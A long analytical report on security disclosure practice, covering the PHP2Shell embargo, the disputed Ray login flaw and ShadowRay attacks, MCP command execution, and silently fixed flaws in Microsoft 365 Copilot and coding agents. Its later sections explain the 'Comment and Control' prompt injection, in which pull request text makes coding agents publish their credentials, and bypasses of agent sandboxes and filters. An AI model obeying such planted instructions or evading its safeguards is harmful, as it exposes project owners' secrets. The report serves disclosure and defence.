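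Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that nobody had confirmed any exploits and that the vendors had seen only probing. He also said that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, but Lorenc said he notified the group immediately. Both statements could be true if the group Lorenc told didn't include the maintainers.

Barnes sided with the Foundation in his article on the embargo. He argued that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first probe would never last. That seems right as a general rule, but Lorenc had better grounds for worry than Barnes allowed. Calif's video had been circulating for almost twelve hours, and Amazon later reported several attempts on its decoy servers that morning. Even so, the gain was small, since far more people almost certainly get PHP from other distributors than from Chainguard. Dusch also says anyone can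 now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. If Lorenc thought the embargo had failed, asking the maintainers to release at once would have been better for nearly everyone, though the maintainers might have refused because distributors were still packaging the fix.

### Who saw attacks, and when

Reports conflict on when exploitation began, partly because some observers count every request that resembles the attack while others count only compromised servers. Several observers run honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers try. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from Amazon, Wiz and others, and *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) adds one honeypot operator's records.

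| Observer | Date (UTC) | What the observer found | Did the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | October 17 | One attempt on a honeypot, through an anonymity service | Unknown |
| OffSeq | October 20, 21:57 | First suspicious request to its honeypots | These decoys cannot show success |
| Amazon | October 21, from 02:00 | Several exploit programs and more attempts, probably by different attackers | Unknown |
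| PHP Foundation | Up to the release on October 21 | Exploit programs circulating online | Found none that worked |
| Adel Karimi of Perplexity | October 24 | Attack on a honeypot running an unpatched version | Yes |
| Dream, a security company | October 25 | Traces of a campaign against 25 servers | Yes, with full control |

The attempt on October 17 is the hardest to explain. Amazon suspects a real attacker, because the sender hid behind an anonymity service and chose a honeypot, but it doesn't know how the sender learned of the flaw. Someone may have leaked the details, or an attacker may have found the flaw independently. OffSeq received its first request two hours after Calif's video, but is less sure about that one because the request lacked a telltale part of the attack. Clear examples reached OffSeq's honeypots only after the patch.

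Estimates of the scale of the attacks are also hard to reconcile. On October 22, Riley (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that there had been millions of attempts, whereas Wiz later wrote that it had seen only a limited number. An attempt takes almost no effort and may have no chance of working. Dusch found that several exploits shown in screenshots on social media worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

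Dream described its case as an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that reached systems in a US government-affiliated environment. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) described what seems to be the same campaign but counted 24 compromised firewalls, with targets in four countries. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to gain full control, much as Nguyen had warned in Microsoft's case.

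Either number is tiny beside the 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP cited in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). One explanation in Tsai's collection, from the computer scientist Steve Bagley, is that the attack needs successive requests to reach the same slot on a server. The attack works on a quiet test machine but often fails on a busy site because other visitors' requests get in between. Firewall rules may have stopped other attacks, and hundreds of sites had gone offline while they waited for the patch.

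By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The early warnings did make the attack sound easier than it proved for most attackers, but "hysteria" seems unfair because Wiz's partners had privately shown the company exploits that worked against a variety of targets. The danger hasn't passed either. Greig reported that Cisco's security researchers estimated about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

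### Who gets the credit

Several organizations claim at least some of the credit for the discovery. Wiz wrote that its researchers had uncovered the vulnerabilities. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol got much of the press attention. Calif reported the flaws first, but it credited another researcher with initially discovering them and developing an exploit, according to Greig. The Foundation points to its own developer's observation in 2024.

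Calif traces the history further back, to 2004, when its colleague Stefan Esser found a related attack on PHP's memory limit. It also mentions a memory bug reported in 2020 that looked harmless at the time. The Foundation and Calif disagree slightly over how the audit came about. The Foundation says it got PHP into Patch the Planet, while Calif says it picked PHP as a target and that Esser introduced it to Dusch.

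Most of these claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. The maintainers had noticed a weakness, Calif showed that it could give an attacker control of a server, and OpenAI and Wiz found more ways to gain that control. AI seems to have mattered most in turning the weakness into a working attack.

The Foundation had already scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it evidently didn't learn how serious the problem was, since it says it became alarmed in August. Calif hadn't expected to find anything critical, because it believed that every AI lab had already searched PHP thoroughly. It says it succeeded by asking the right questions about Esser's old findings. Early access to a strong model was therefore not enough to protect PHP without someone who knew where to look.

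OpenAI's statement about beating attackers is probably true, but the lead was short. Amazon recorded the first suspected attack less than ten weeks after Calif's report, while the patch was still secret.

### What near-simultaneous finds imply

Before AI models could find serious flaws, researchers had already studied how often different people independently find the same vulnerability. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 percent of such vulnerabilities within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and phone software, and put the yearly rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent. The two groups measured different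 things, but both estimates suggested that someone who kept a flaw secret for a few months would usually still be the only one who knew of it.

Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause for PHP2Shell on the same day, and Wiz's report arrived 13 days later. If the chance of a second finder appearing were a steady 20 percent a year, the chance of one appearing within 13 days would be less than 1 percent.

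That calculation doesn't give a new rate. PHP2Shell is one case, and it is famous partly because several groups found it. OpenAI also supplied the model and ran the program Calif was working in. The reports may have been independent in that neither finder copied the other, but both had the same target and tool. Wiz is better evidence because it worked separately, though it also relied on frontier models.

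Shared tools may be the most important change. The older estimates describe people with different skills, looking in different places at different times. When a better model comes out, everyone with access gains much the same ability in the same week, and many of them will use it on the same popular software. Rediscoveries would then come in bursts after a release. Microsoft's engineers were planning for such a burst when they treated May 31 as a deadline. A fixed disclosure period of 60 or 90 days doesn't account for these bursts, because keeping a flaw secret may be fairly safe for months while few people have the best model, but hardly safe once everyone does.

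Another worry is that a tip can make a flaw easier to find. Knowing that there is something to find makes it worthwhile to keep looking, and naming the product narrows the search. Lorenc said that his company, Chainguard, found the flaw in one night with a frontier model and a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, but a researcher had just told it that something was coming. Calif, which had no such tip, needed old research and a few days.

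For ordinary software, Lorenc's story is weak evidence against Project Zero's argument that learning a flaw exists barely helps an attacker. He had an incentive to stress how easy the discovery was, because that was one of his reasons for breaking the embargo. A hint from someone inside the embargo is also a much stronger lead than a routine notice that some flaw awaits repair. Still, such notices look riskier now than when Project Zero began publishing them in 2025.

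### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew on the PHP response to propose a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, described its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
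2. Some affected organizations get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, for example, while a security company writes firewall rules.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and CISA, as well as international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors, service providers and operators.
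5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping operators to install it.

Whether an organization hears about a flaw early depends on how far it can protect others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which might be a list of warning signs for one and a working exploit for another. The group reconsiders the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, or repairs stall.

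The main objection is that giving more organizations early notice makes leaks more likely. Suppose each organization has a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret, independently of the others. With 10 organizations, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent. With 100, it is about 63 percent. Adermann said that close to 100 vendors were working under the PHP embargo. The real chances are unknown and surely differ between organizations, but it is hard to dispute that the risk grows as more of them are told.

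The three breaches in October had different causes, though, and a smaller circle would not have prevented them all. Calif found the flaw, so it would have been in even the smallest group, and its video was an accident. Chainguard received the patch because it was a distributor, and leaving it out would have prevented it from releasing the patch early. The forum user who spread the news said they hadn't known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, so clearer labels on whatever they saw might have prevented the third breach.

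Telling fewer people has risks too. A distributor that learns of a patch along with the public leaves its users exposed until it has prepared its own build, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. OpenAI's plan is meant to limit the danger by telling the largest group last, shortly before the release. That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the risk. Chainguard received the full details just five days before the planned release, and the embargo still ended early.

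OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks, and how long disclosure windows should run. Enforcement may be the harder problem, because an embargo is only an agreement. If a company breaks one, maintainers can exclude it from the next early notice, but then its customers, who did nothing wrong, would be among the last to get the fix.

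## A disputed flaw in the Ray computing framework

Everyone involved in the PHP case agreed that there was a vulnerability, but in Ray's case the two sides disagreed. Anyscale, the company behind the AI program, accepted that a stranger who could reach a computer running Ray could make it run any command, but did not consider this a flaw. During the dispute, criminals took over machines at many companies.

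### An interface without a login

A large AI model doesn't fit in one computer's memory, so companies spread the work of training and running it over many computers. Ray is free software that distributes ordinary code, written in the language Python, over a cluster, which is a group of connected machines. Ray had more than 237 million downloads by the time it joined the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute*. Anyscale lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

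A user gives a Ray cluster work by sending it a job, which can be any program. Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who had sent a job. Working without this check is convenient and fairly safe inside a network that only a company's own engineers can enter. But if the cluster can be reached from the open internet, a stranger can send it a job without a password. The stranger's program can then usually read whatever the cluster's own programs can read, such as models, training data and database passwords. Criminals can also mine cryptocurrency on the graphics chips that many of the machines have.

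### Anyscale's case

Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox found the open interface in August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale that year, some of them at the same time. Anyscale fixed all but CVE-2023-48022, the missing login. It wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* (November 30, 2023) that the missing login was not a vulnerability, "or even a bug".

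The argument has some merit. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyscale designed it on the assumption that anyone who can reach the interface is already a trusted user, so running code gives that person no new power. Under this design, protection belongs outside the cluster, in a firewall or a private network. Anyscale also warns users plainly in Ray's documentation that anybody who can reach the relevant ports can run code on the cluster.

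Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back because it feared a "facade of security", in which users might trust the login and stop protecting the network around it. A login could also break existing clusters, since every machine and program that connects would need the same secret. The design can work well if someone restricts access to the network. Red Hat accepts that Ray leaves security to the people who deploy it, and its OpenShift AI platform now restricts network access to Ray clusters by default.

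The weak point is the assumption that users would read the warning and act on it. Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, encouraged people to open the dashboard on all network connections. A firewall may still keep strangers out, but anyone who followed the guide had one fewer barrier. Anyscale also had a login on its own paid service, so it evidently thought one was worthwhile there. In the same November post, it conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login to Ray in a future release.

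### What "disputed" meant to a scanner

The public CVE record is labeled "disputed". *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is meant only for a strictly controlled network. Under the CVE Program's rules, the label means the program has not decided which side is right.

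Most companies never read such entries themselves and instead run a scanner, a program that compares the software they use with a database of known vulnerabilities. Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed entries, including this one, which had a CVSS score of 9.8. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, OSV, didn't contain it in March 2024. The industry experts Oligo talked to had not heard of the CVE or of the interface. A security team could therefore scan its systems, get a clean result and still have a cluster that accepted commands from strangers. Oligo calls this a "shadow vulnerability".

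OSV has since added the entry, with a note that it is disputed, as OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* shows.

### The attacks that Oligo found

In March 2024 Oligo reported that criminals had been using the open interface for about seven months. The oldest trace was a command that opened a remote connection for an attacker on September 5, 2023, almost three months before the CVE appeared. An embargo could hardly have prevented this, because Ray's makers had never hidden the fact that the interface had no login.

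Most of the clusters Oligo identified already contained programs for mining cryptocurrency or controlling the machines remotely. The researchers could see much of this because Ray's dashboard displays past jobs, including the attackers'. The researchers also found database passwords, keys to cloud accounts, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo reported the clusters and sent in the OpenAI tokens through OpenAI's bug bounty program.

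Oligo's headline refers to thousands of compromised servers, while its text refers to hundreds of compromised clusters. Both can be true, since a cluster contains many machines, but Oligo didn't explain how it arrived at the larger figure. It also estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. The most expensive machine it mentioned cost $858,480 a year to rent, so a year's rent on about 1,160 of them would account for the whole sum. The estimate reflects the price of the hardware, and the criminals surely earned far less.

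Anyscale continued to regard protection as the responsibility of the companies using Ray, according to Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks*. But on March 27, 2024, it announced a tool to help them check whether a cluster's ports were open to outsiders, as Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) records.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second, more ambitious wave by a group calling itself IronErn440, which may have been active since September 2024. The group used captured clusters to search for other open ones, so the attack spread by itself. Its programs used only about 60 percent of a machine's capacity to avoid notice, and shut down rival criminals' mining programs. Leftover comments in the code suggested that a language model had written parts of it. The group kept its programs on the code-hosting site GitLab, which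 removed them on November 5, 2025, after a report from Oligo. Five days later the group was using GitHub. When GitHub blocked its account on November 17, the group opened another within two hours.

Oligo researchers used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to count the Ray servers exposed to the internet. They report more than 230,000 in one passage and "over 200,000" in another. Some were honeypots, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. The growth is also uncertain, because Lumelsky and Elbaz give the earlier number as a few thousand but call the increase tenfold, which would make the earlier number nearer 20,000. The damage to individual victims is clearer. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models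 and data.

### Would a plain label have stopped this?

Oligo's evidence supports only a weaker version of its claim that the dispute caused much of the harm. The first attacks came before the flaw was labelled disputed, and the number of exposed servers rose steeply after ShadowRay had become well known. The second campaign was well under way in November 2025, although both NVD and OSV listed the vulnerability by then.

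An ordinary CVE would also have suited this problem poorly. A scanner that reads version numbers can detect Ray but not whether strangers can reach it, so it would have raised the same alarm for a closed cluster and an open one. In 2024 there was no safe version to install. Even so, an alarm with a note to check the firewall would have been much more useful than no alarm. The "disputed" label probably deprived some defenders of their only warning, though the missing login and open networks caused most of the damage.

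### Ray gets its login

Saglam (2025) announced a login for Ray in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on November 21, 2025, three days after Oligo's second report and almost two years after Anyscale's promise. Saglam called the lack of a login "a missing layer". Version 2.52.0 could require a token, a shared secret, with every request, but users had to turn this on themselves.

That default led to a second dispute. The security company VulnCheck gave it a separate CVE, crediting Jonathan Leitschuh, and rated it 9.3 in its *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. Six days later VulnCheck withdrew the CVE at the request of MITRE, the nonprofit that operates the CVE Program. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the new CVE conflicted with the old one and "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security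 model". GitHub's advisory on the same default still remained in OSV with a critical rating, as OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) shows. Defenders therefore saw the problem differently depending on which database their scanner used.

Anyscale has since moved toward its critics' position. Version 2.59 turned the login on by default for clusters that run on one machine, although one common way of starting such a cluster still gives only a warning if no token exists. Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster, and according to Ray's documentation, users should distribute tokens to their machines before they upgrade. Users who want no login have to switch it off, and they get a warning that anyone who can reach the ports can run code. Users of older versions have no such protection unless they set it up. Tokens also travel unencrypted over an ordinary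 web connection, so Anyscale's old advice about closed networks still applies.

A closed network may not be enough to protect Ray. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, reported in August that attackers had exploited a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which let them reach Ray through a web browser. They could get in through the browser of a developer inside the trusted network. Ray's makers fixed this flaw in version 2.52.0.

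### The same answer from Anthropic

In April 2026 the company OX Security made a similar complaint about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 so that AI models could use outside tools and data. In one common arrangement, called stdio, the AI application starts a tool as a program on the same computer, using a command from a settings file. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* warned that Anthropic's software kits for MCP run whatever command they receive. If a product lets an outsider influence that command, the outsider can take over the machine.

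OX had contacted Anthropic on January 7. Anthropic replied that this was an explicit part of how such tools work and that the design was "a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical post by the developer of a competing tool. Anthropic didn't change the design, but it added advice to its security policy to use stdio tools with caution. It didn't object when OX said it would publish.

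The reasoning resembles Anyscale's. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that a malicious tool can already run any code because the user started it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, explains that defenders of the design also value flexibility, because a universal standard has to work with tools nobody has thought of yet.

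Anthropic's position seems stronger than Anyscale's in one respect. An open Ray cluster ran commands from anyone who connected, whereas stdio becomes dangerous only when another product passes a stranger's text into the command. In the code editor Windsurf, for example, hidden instructions could make the AI model change the settings file, and the editor then ran the new command without the user's approval. Cursor, a rival editor, prompts the user to accept the change first. It therefore made sense that the CVEs went to Windsurf and other products built on MCP. But only three of the ten products in OX's table had a patch.

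Oligo had found machines that criminals already controlled, whereas OX carried out its own demonstrations. OX ran commands on six live services and got a harmless test tool into nine of eleven MCP directories. It also confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers through Shodan, and its much-quoted figure of 200,000 is an estimate of the possible total.

Anthropic's claim that developers could check the commands themselves was weaker. The makers of Flowise, a program for building AI applications, had tried this by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters, but OX got past the filter in one step through a command on the approved list. That is a good reason to put protection in the standard itself, though it also counts against a list of approved commands, which was one of OX's four proposals. Another proposal was to require developers to switch on a clearly labeled dangerous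 mode before a command could include changeable parts. This would have kept the flexibility and made the risk hard to overlook, much as Ray's new opt-out does. Anthropic declined this proposal and the other three.

### Who should decide

A vendor is the best judge of what its software is meant to do, but a poor judge of whether customers are safe. Their safety depends on how they install the software, and admitting a vulnerability creates work and embarrassment for the vendor. It is also easy to answer that a flaw is "by design", and GitHub has likewise described a finding in its Copilot assistant as a known limitation. When MITRE used Anyscale's own security model as the test in 2025, it came close to letting a vendor remove a problem from the CVE list by documenting it.

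Finders shouldn't have the final say on what counts as a flaw either. Many useful programs are designed to run commands, and a security company gains attention by calling one of them critically flawed. If every feature that runs commands got a CVE, defenders would receive many alerts with no patch to install.

The CVE Program's refusal to take sides in 2023 was therefore reasonable. The problem was that scanner makers left the flaw out because it was disputed. They could instead show disputed entries with both positions and the setting to check, so that each company could decide for its own network. Once someone has confirmed attacks, disagreement over whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability should no longer delay a warning. CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities is a good model because it lists flaws that attackers are using.

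In deciding whether a vendor should change a design, the effort required seems a better guide than blame. Anyscale could add one login, while the owners of thousands of clusters each had to configure a firewall correctly. The login took real work and will break some older setups, but Anyscale had accepted in 2023 that it would be useful, and the second wave of attacks began before Anyscale released it.

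## Flaws fixed without public notice in Microsoft 365 Copilot and three coding agents

Zack Korman reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in July 2025. Microsoft fixed it in about six weeks but decided not to tell customers, although the flaw might have left gaps in their security records. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid the researcher Aonan Guan for showing that strangers could take over their coding agents, which are AI systems that read and change software projects, but none of the three companies published an advisory. In both cases, the public heard about the problem from the person who found it.

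### A file missing from Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. When an employee asks it to summarize a report stored on the company's SharePoint site, Copilot opens the file. Microsoft's audit log should show who asked and which file Copilot opened.

Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was trying to produce such log entries because his company was building a feature that relied on them. On July 4 he noticed they were unreliable. He explained in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he then found he could cause the problem at will by asking Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it. He says this worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot.

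Korman describes the resulting log as empty. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log entries existed but lacked details of the file. If so, a company could still see that someone had used Copilot at a certain time, but not what Copilot had read. That is a smaller loss than having no entry, though investigators usually want to know about the file.

Korman's example is an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competing business. Companies also use these logs as evidence in lawsuits, and those that hold medical records may need them to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. An incomplete log can be worse than none, because an investigator who finds no entry for a file may conclude that nobody opened it.

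An honest employee could also trigger the flaw. Korman first ran into it by accident, so other people probably did too. Microsoft hasn't said how many companies have gaps in their logs.

### From report to fix

- **August 2024:** Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described the logging problem in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.
- **July 4, 2025:** Korman found the problem and reported it to Microsoft.
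- **July 7:** Microsoft changed the status of his report to "reproducing", meaning that its staff were trying to confirm the problem.
- **July 10:** Korman went to collect more evidence and found that Copilot's behavior had already changed. The status was still "reproducing".
- **August 2:** Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on August 17 and that he could publish from August 18.
- **August 14:** On a call, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the flaw.
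- **August 17:** Microsoft completed the fix.
- **August 19:** Korman published his account.

When Korman asked why Copilot had changed before anyone had confirmed his report, Microsoft updated the report's status without explanation. He compared the status page to a pizza chain's delivery tracker. His complaint is mostly about courtesy, and six weeks is a reasonable time for a fix. Bargury's talk makes Microsoft's record look much worse, because it means the problem had already been public for about a year. Korman learned of the talk only later and added it to his post.

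### Microsoft's reasons for issuing no CVE

Korman asked when the flaw would get a CVE. Microsoft replied that it gives CVEs to fixes that customers must act on, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically.

That had been Microsoft's policy three years earlier. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) explained that a 2019 CVE Program rule allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to do something to resolve it. But in June 2024, *Toward greater transparency* (2024) promised CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers had nothing to install. According to heise online, Microsoft made this promise after attackers, presumably Chinese, stole a master key for its cloud service Azure.

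Korman sent Microsoft a link to its policy. Microsoft then gave a different reason, that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman had not heard of any rating until then. He accepts that this reason fits the 2024 policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong.

The CVE Program's newer rule supports his position. Under it, a vendor authorized to assign CVE IDs should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm or "requires action or risk assessment" by someone else. A company whose log may have omitted files has a risk to assess, even if it has no update to install. Microsoft broke no binding rule, since the wording is "should", but its cutoff at "critical" is clearly narrower than the program recommends.

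Severity ratings are also a poor guide for this kind of flaw. In its severity guide for online services, Microsoft considers the data a service holds and how far a vulnerability exposes that data. The Copilot flaw mainly removed evidence that someone had read a file. A scale built around exposure may well rank lost evidence lower than a leak, even though a company needs that evidence to detect a leak.

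Microsoft could also have told customers without issuing a CVE. In its 2022 account, it said it notifies customers when it detects that they were affected, messaging the people involved where possible. That works badly when the flaw removes the usual signs of an impact. Microsoft may have internal records showing which companies' logs were incomplete. If it doesn't, it could have written to every company that used Copilot.

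### Microsoft's practice since then

Microsoft appears to have kept its 2024 policy of publishing CVEs for critical flaws. In January 2026 it published one for a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw with a severity score of 9.3. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) marks the flaw as affecting only a hosted service. On May 7 Microsoft published three more critical Copilot CVEs, all for flaws it had fixed on its own servers, according to PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday*. Another flaw like Korman's would still fall below the policy's severity threshold.

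Within weeks, in late August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a similar flaw. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not log four kinds of administrative change. Someone with permission to edit an agent could remove its login, turn off the recording of its conversations and publish the new version without leaving the expected log entries. An outsider could then question the agent anonymously and extract its data.

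Microsoft again rated the problem "important", and all four kinds of change appeared in the log by October. In November, two stopped appearing reliably. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) says the problem persisted in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers reported that they couldn't reproduce it. Customers who knew only that Microsoft had fixed the logging would have trusted it too much.

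Justin O'Leary reported in March 2026 that a user with limited rights in an Azure backup service could gain full control of a cluster of machines. Microsoft rejected the report. O'Leary says the company then quietly changed the service, and no CVE followed, according to Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability*. This is weaker evidence of a silent fix than Korman's case, because Microsoft never agreed that O'Leary had found a vulnerability.

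The flaw Korman described does appear in a public database, the AI Incident Database, as *Incident 1218*. A company that learns of flaws through CVEs would be unlikely to see that entry, which relies entirely on his post.

### How text on GitHub took over three agents

On April 15, 2026, Guan published an attack he had worked on with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called it "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked machines.

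Anyone can propose a change to a public software project's code on GitHub (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). Many projects use a service called GitHub Actions to run programs automatically when this happens, and some of those programs are AI agents. One might check a proposed change for security flaws. The project's owners give the agent credentials, such as a key for paid access to an AI model and a token that lets it write to the project.

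Comment and Control is a form of prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in the title or text of a contribution, telling the agent to look up the credentials available to it and include them in its answer, which the attacker can then read on GitHub. The attacker needs no server, and in most versions nobody at the project has to click on anything. Guan's post, republished as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), compares this to phishing, in which criminals exploit employees' need to read messages from outsiders.

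Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review copied the title of a pull request into the model's instructions, then published the stolen credentials as though they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action accepted a fake section of "trusted" content and posted its own key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack. Someone at the project had to assign an issue to it, but the harmful instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub's web page doesn't display. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, had also added three protections around the model: filtering credentials out of the agent's commands, scanning its work for leaked secrets and restricting its network connections. Guan got past all three. The network restriction didn't stop him because the agent has to send its work to GitHub, and he got the credentials out the same way.

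Not every project that used one of these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub Actions withholds a project's credentials from pull requests from an outsider's copy of the code, so an attack through such a pull request works only if the owners have loosened this setting. Guan says that such projects exist but gives no number. He describes demonstrations by researchers and gives no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

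### What the three vendors did about it

| Agent | Reported | Vendor's severity rating | Bounty | Fix | Public notice before Guan's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | October 2025 | Critical, 9.4 | $100 | Blocked one command | Security advice added to the documentation; no advisory or CVE |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | By April 2026 | None made public | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions | No advisory or CVE |
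| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | By March 2026 | At first, no significant risk; later, a known limitation | $500 | None announced; GitHub was exploring tighter limits | No advisory or CVE |

Anthropic first rated the flaw 9.3. It asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, learned that it could, and raised the rating to 9.4 when it paid the bounty in November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It gave a similar answer about the Model Context Protocol, saying that the behavior was part of the design. But if a tool reads strangers' text and was not designed to withstand hostile text, its users have even more need to know that.

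GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying that the issue was known and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan then took apart the agent's code and showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March. In its final answer, GitHub called the problem an "architectural limitation" that it had already identified.

Neither Anthropic's fix nor Google's removed the underlying weakness. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's agent kept all its tools and received only extra warnings. Anthropic blocked the command he had used. He says another command would do the same job, though he hadn't tried to fully defeat the repaired version. Guan, like David C, would instead limit the agent's authority. He would give it only the tools and credentials its task requires.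 Owners can often set these limits themselves if they are told there is a reason to.

### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program authorizes many vendors, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, to assign CVEs for their own products. The vendor therefore usually decides first whether a flaw in its product gets a CVE, so its written criteria matter a good deal.

In a policy published in November, OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign CVEs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes if they are exploitable and important, but generally not to problems on its own servers. A logging gap like Copilot's would therefore probably get no CVE, however severe, which makes OpenAI's policy narrower than Microsoft's. The policy also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so OpenAI hasn't committed to assigning CVEs to flaws its own staff find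 first.

OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and incorrect configurations. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name. If someone reported an attack like Comment and Control on one of OpenAI's agents, the company could treat it as a vulnerability, as unwanted model behavior or as a user's setup mistake. Treating it as a vulnerability seems right, because the policy covers anything that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality of data, and stealing credentials plainly does.

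Anthropic's handling of two flaws in Claude Code shows that users can miss a flaw even when it has a CVE. Both flaws were in the program's network sandbox, which limits the internet addresses that the agent's commands can reach. From October 20 to November 26, 2025, a setting that should have blocked all outside connections allowed all of them. Anthropic fixed the flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists it under the underlying code library, sandbox-runtime, with a severity of only 1.8. Guan objected that most users of Claude Code had never heard of the library. Someone who checked the CVE list for Claude Code could have missed the entry and never learned that the sandbox had allowed all connections.

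The other flaw let a command reach a forbidden address by disguising it as a permitted one. Guan reported it on April 3, 2026, and later complained that it had no CVE and that the release notes didn't mention it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*) that its own team had found the flaw first. The team had added the fix to the library's public code on March 27 and shipped it to Claude Code users on March 31.

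Those dates explain why Guan wasn't the first to find the flaw, but not why users weren't told about it. They also make the silence harder to defend, because attackers could study the public fix four days before Claude Code users received it.

### Testing the case for silence

The best argument for saying nothing about a fixed flaw is that a notice can do harm. Security teams already receive more alerts than they can investigate, and reading about a flaw that the vendor has fixed leaves them less time for those that are still open. A notice can also teach attackers a method that works on other products. Silence is therefore the better choice when customers don't need to do anything and attackers could learn from the notice.

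In 2024, Microsoft partly addressed the complaint about wasted time. It acknowledged that some customers don't want CVEs that require no action, so it labeled those entries and let customers filter them out.

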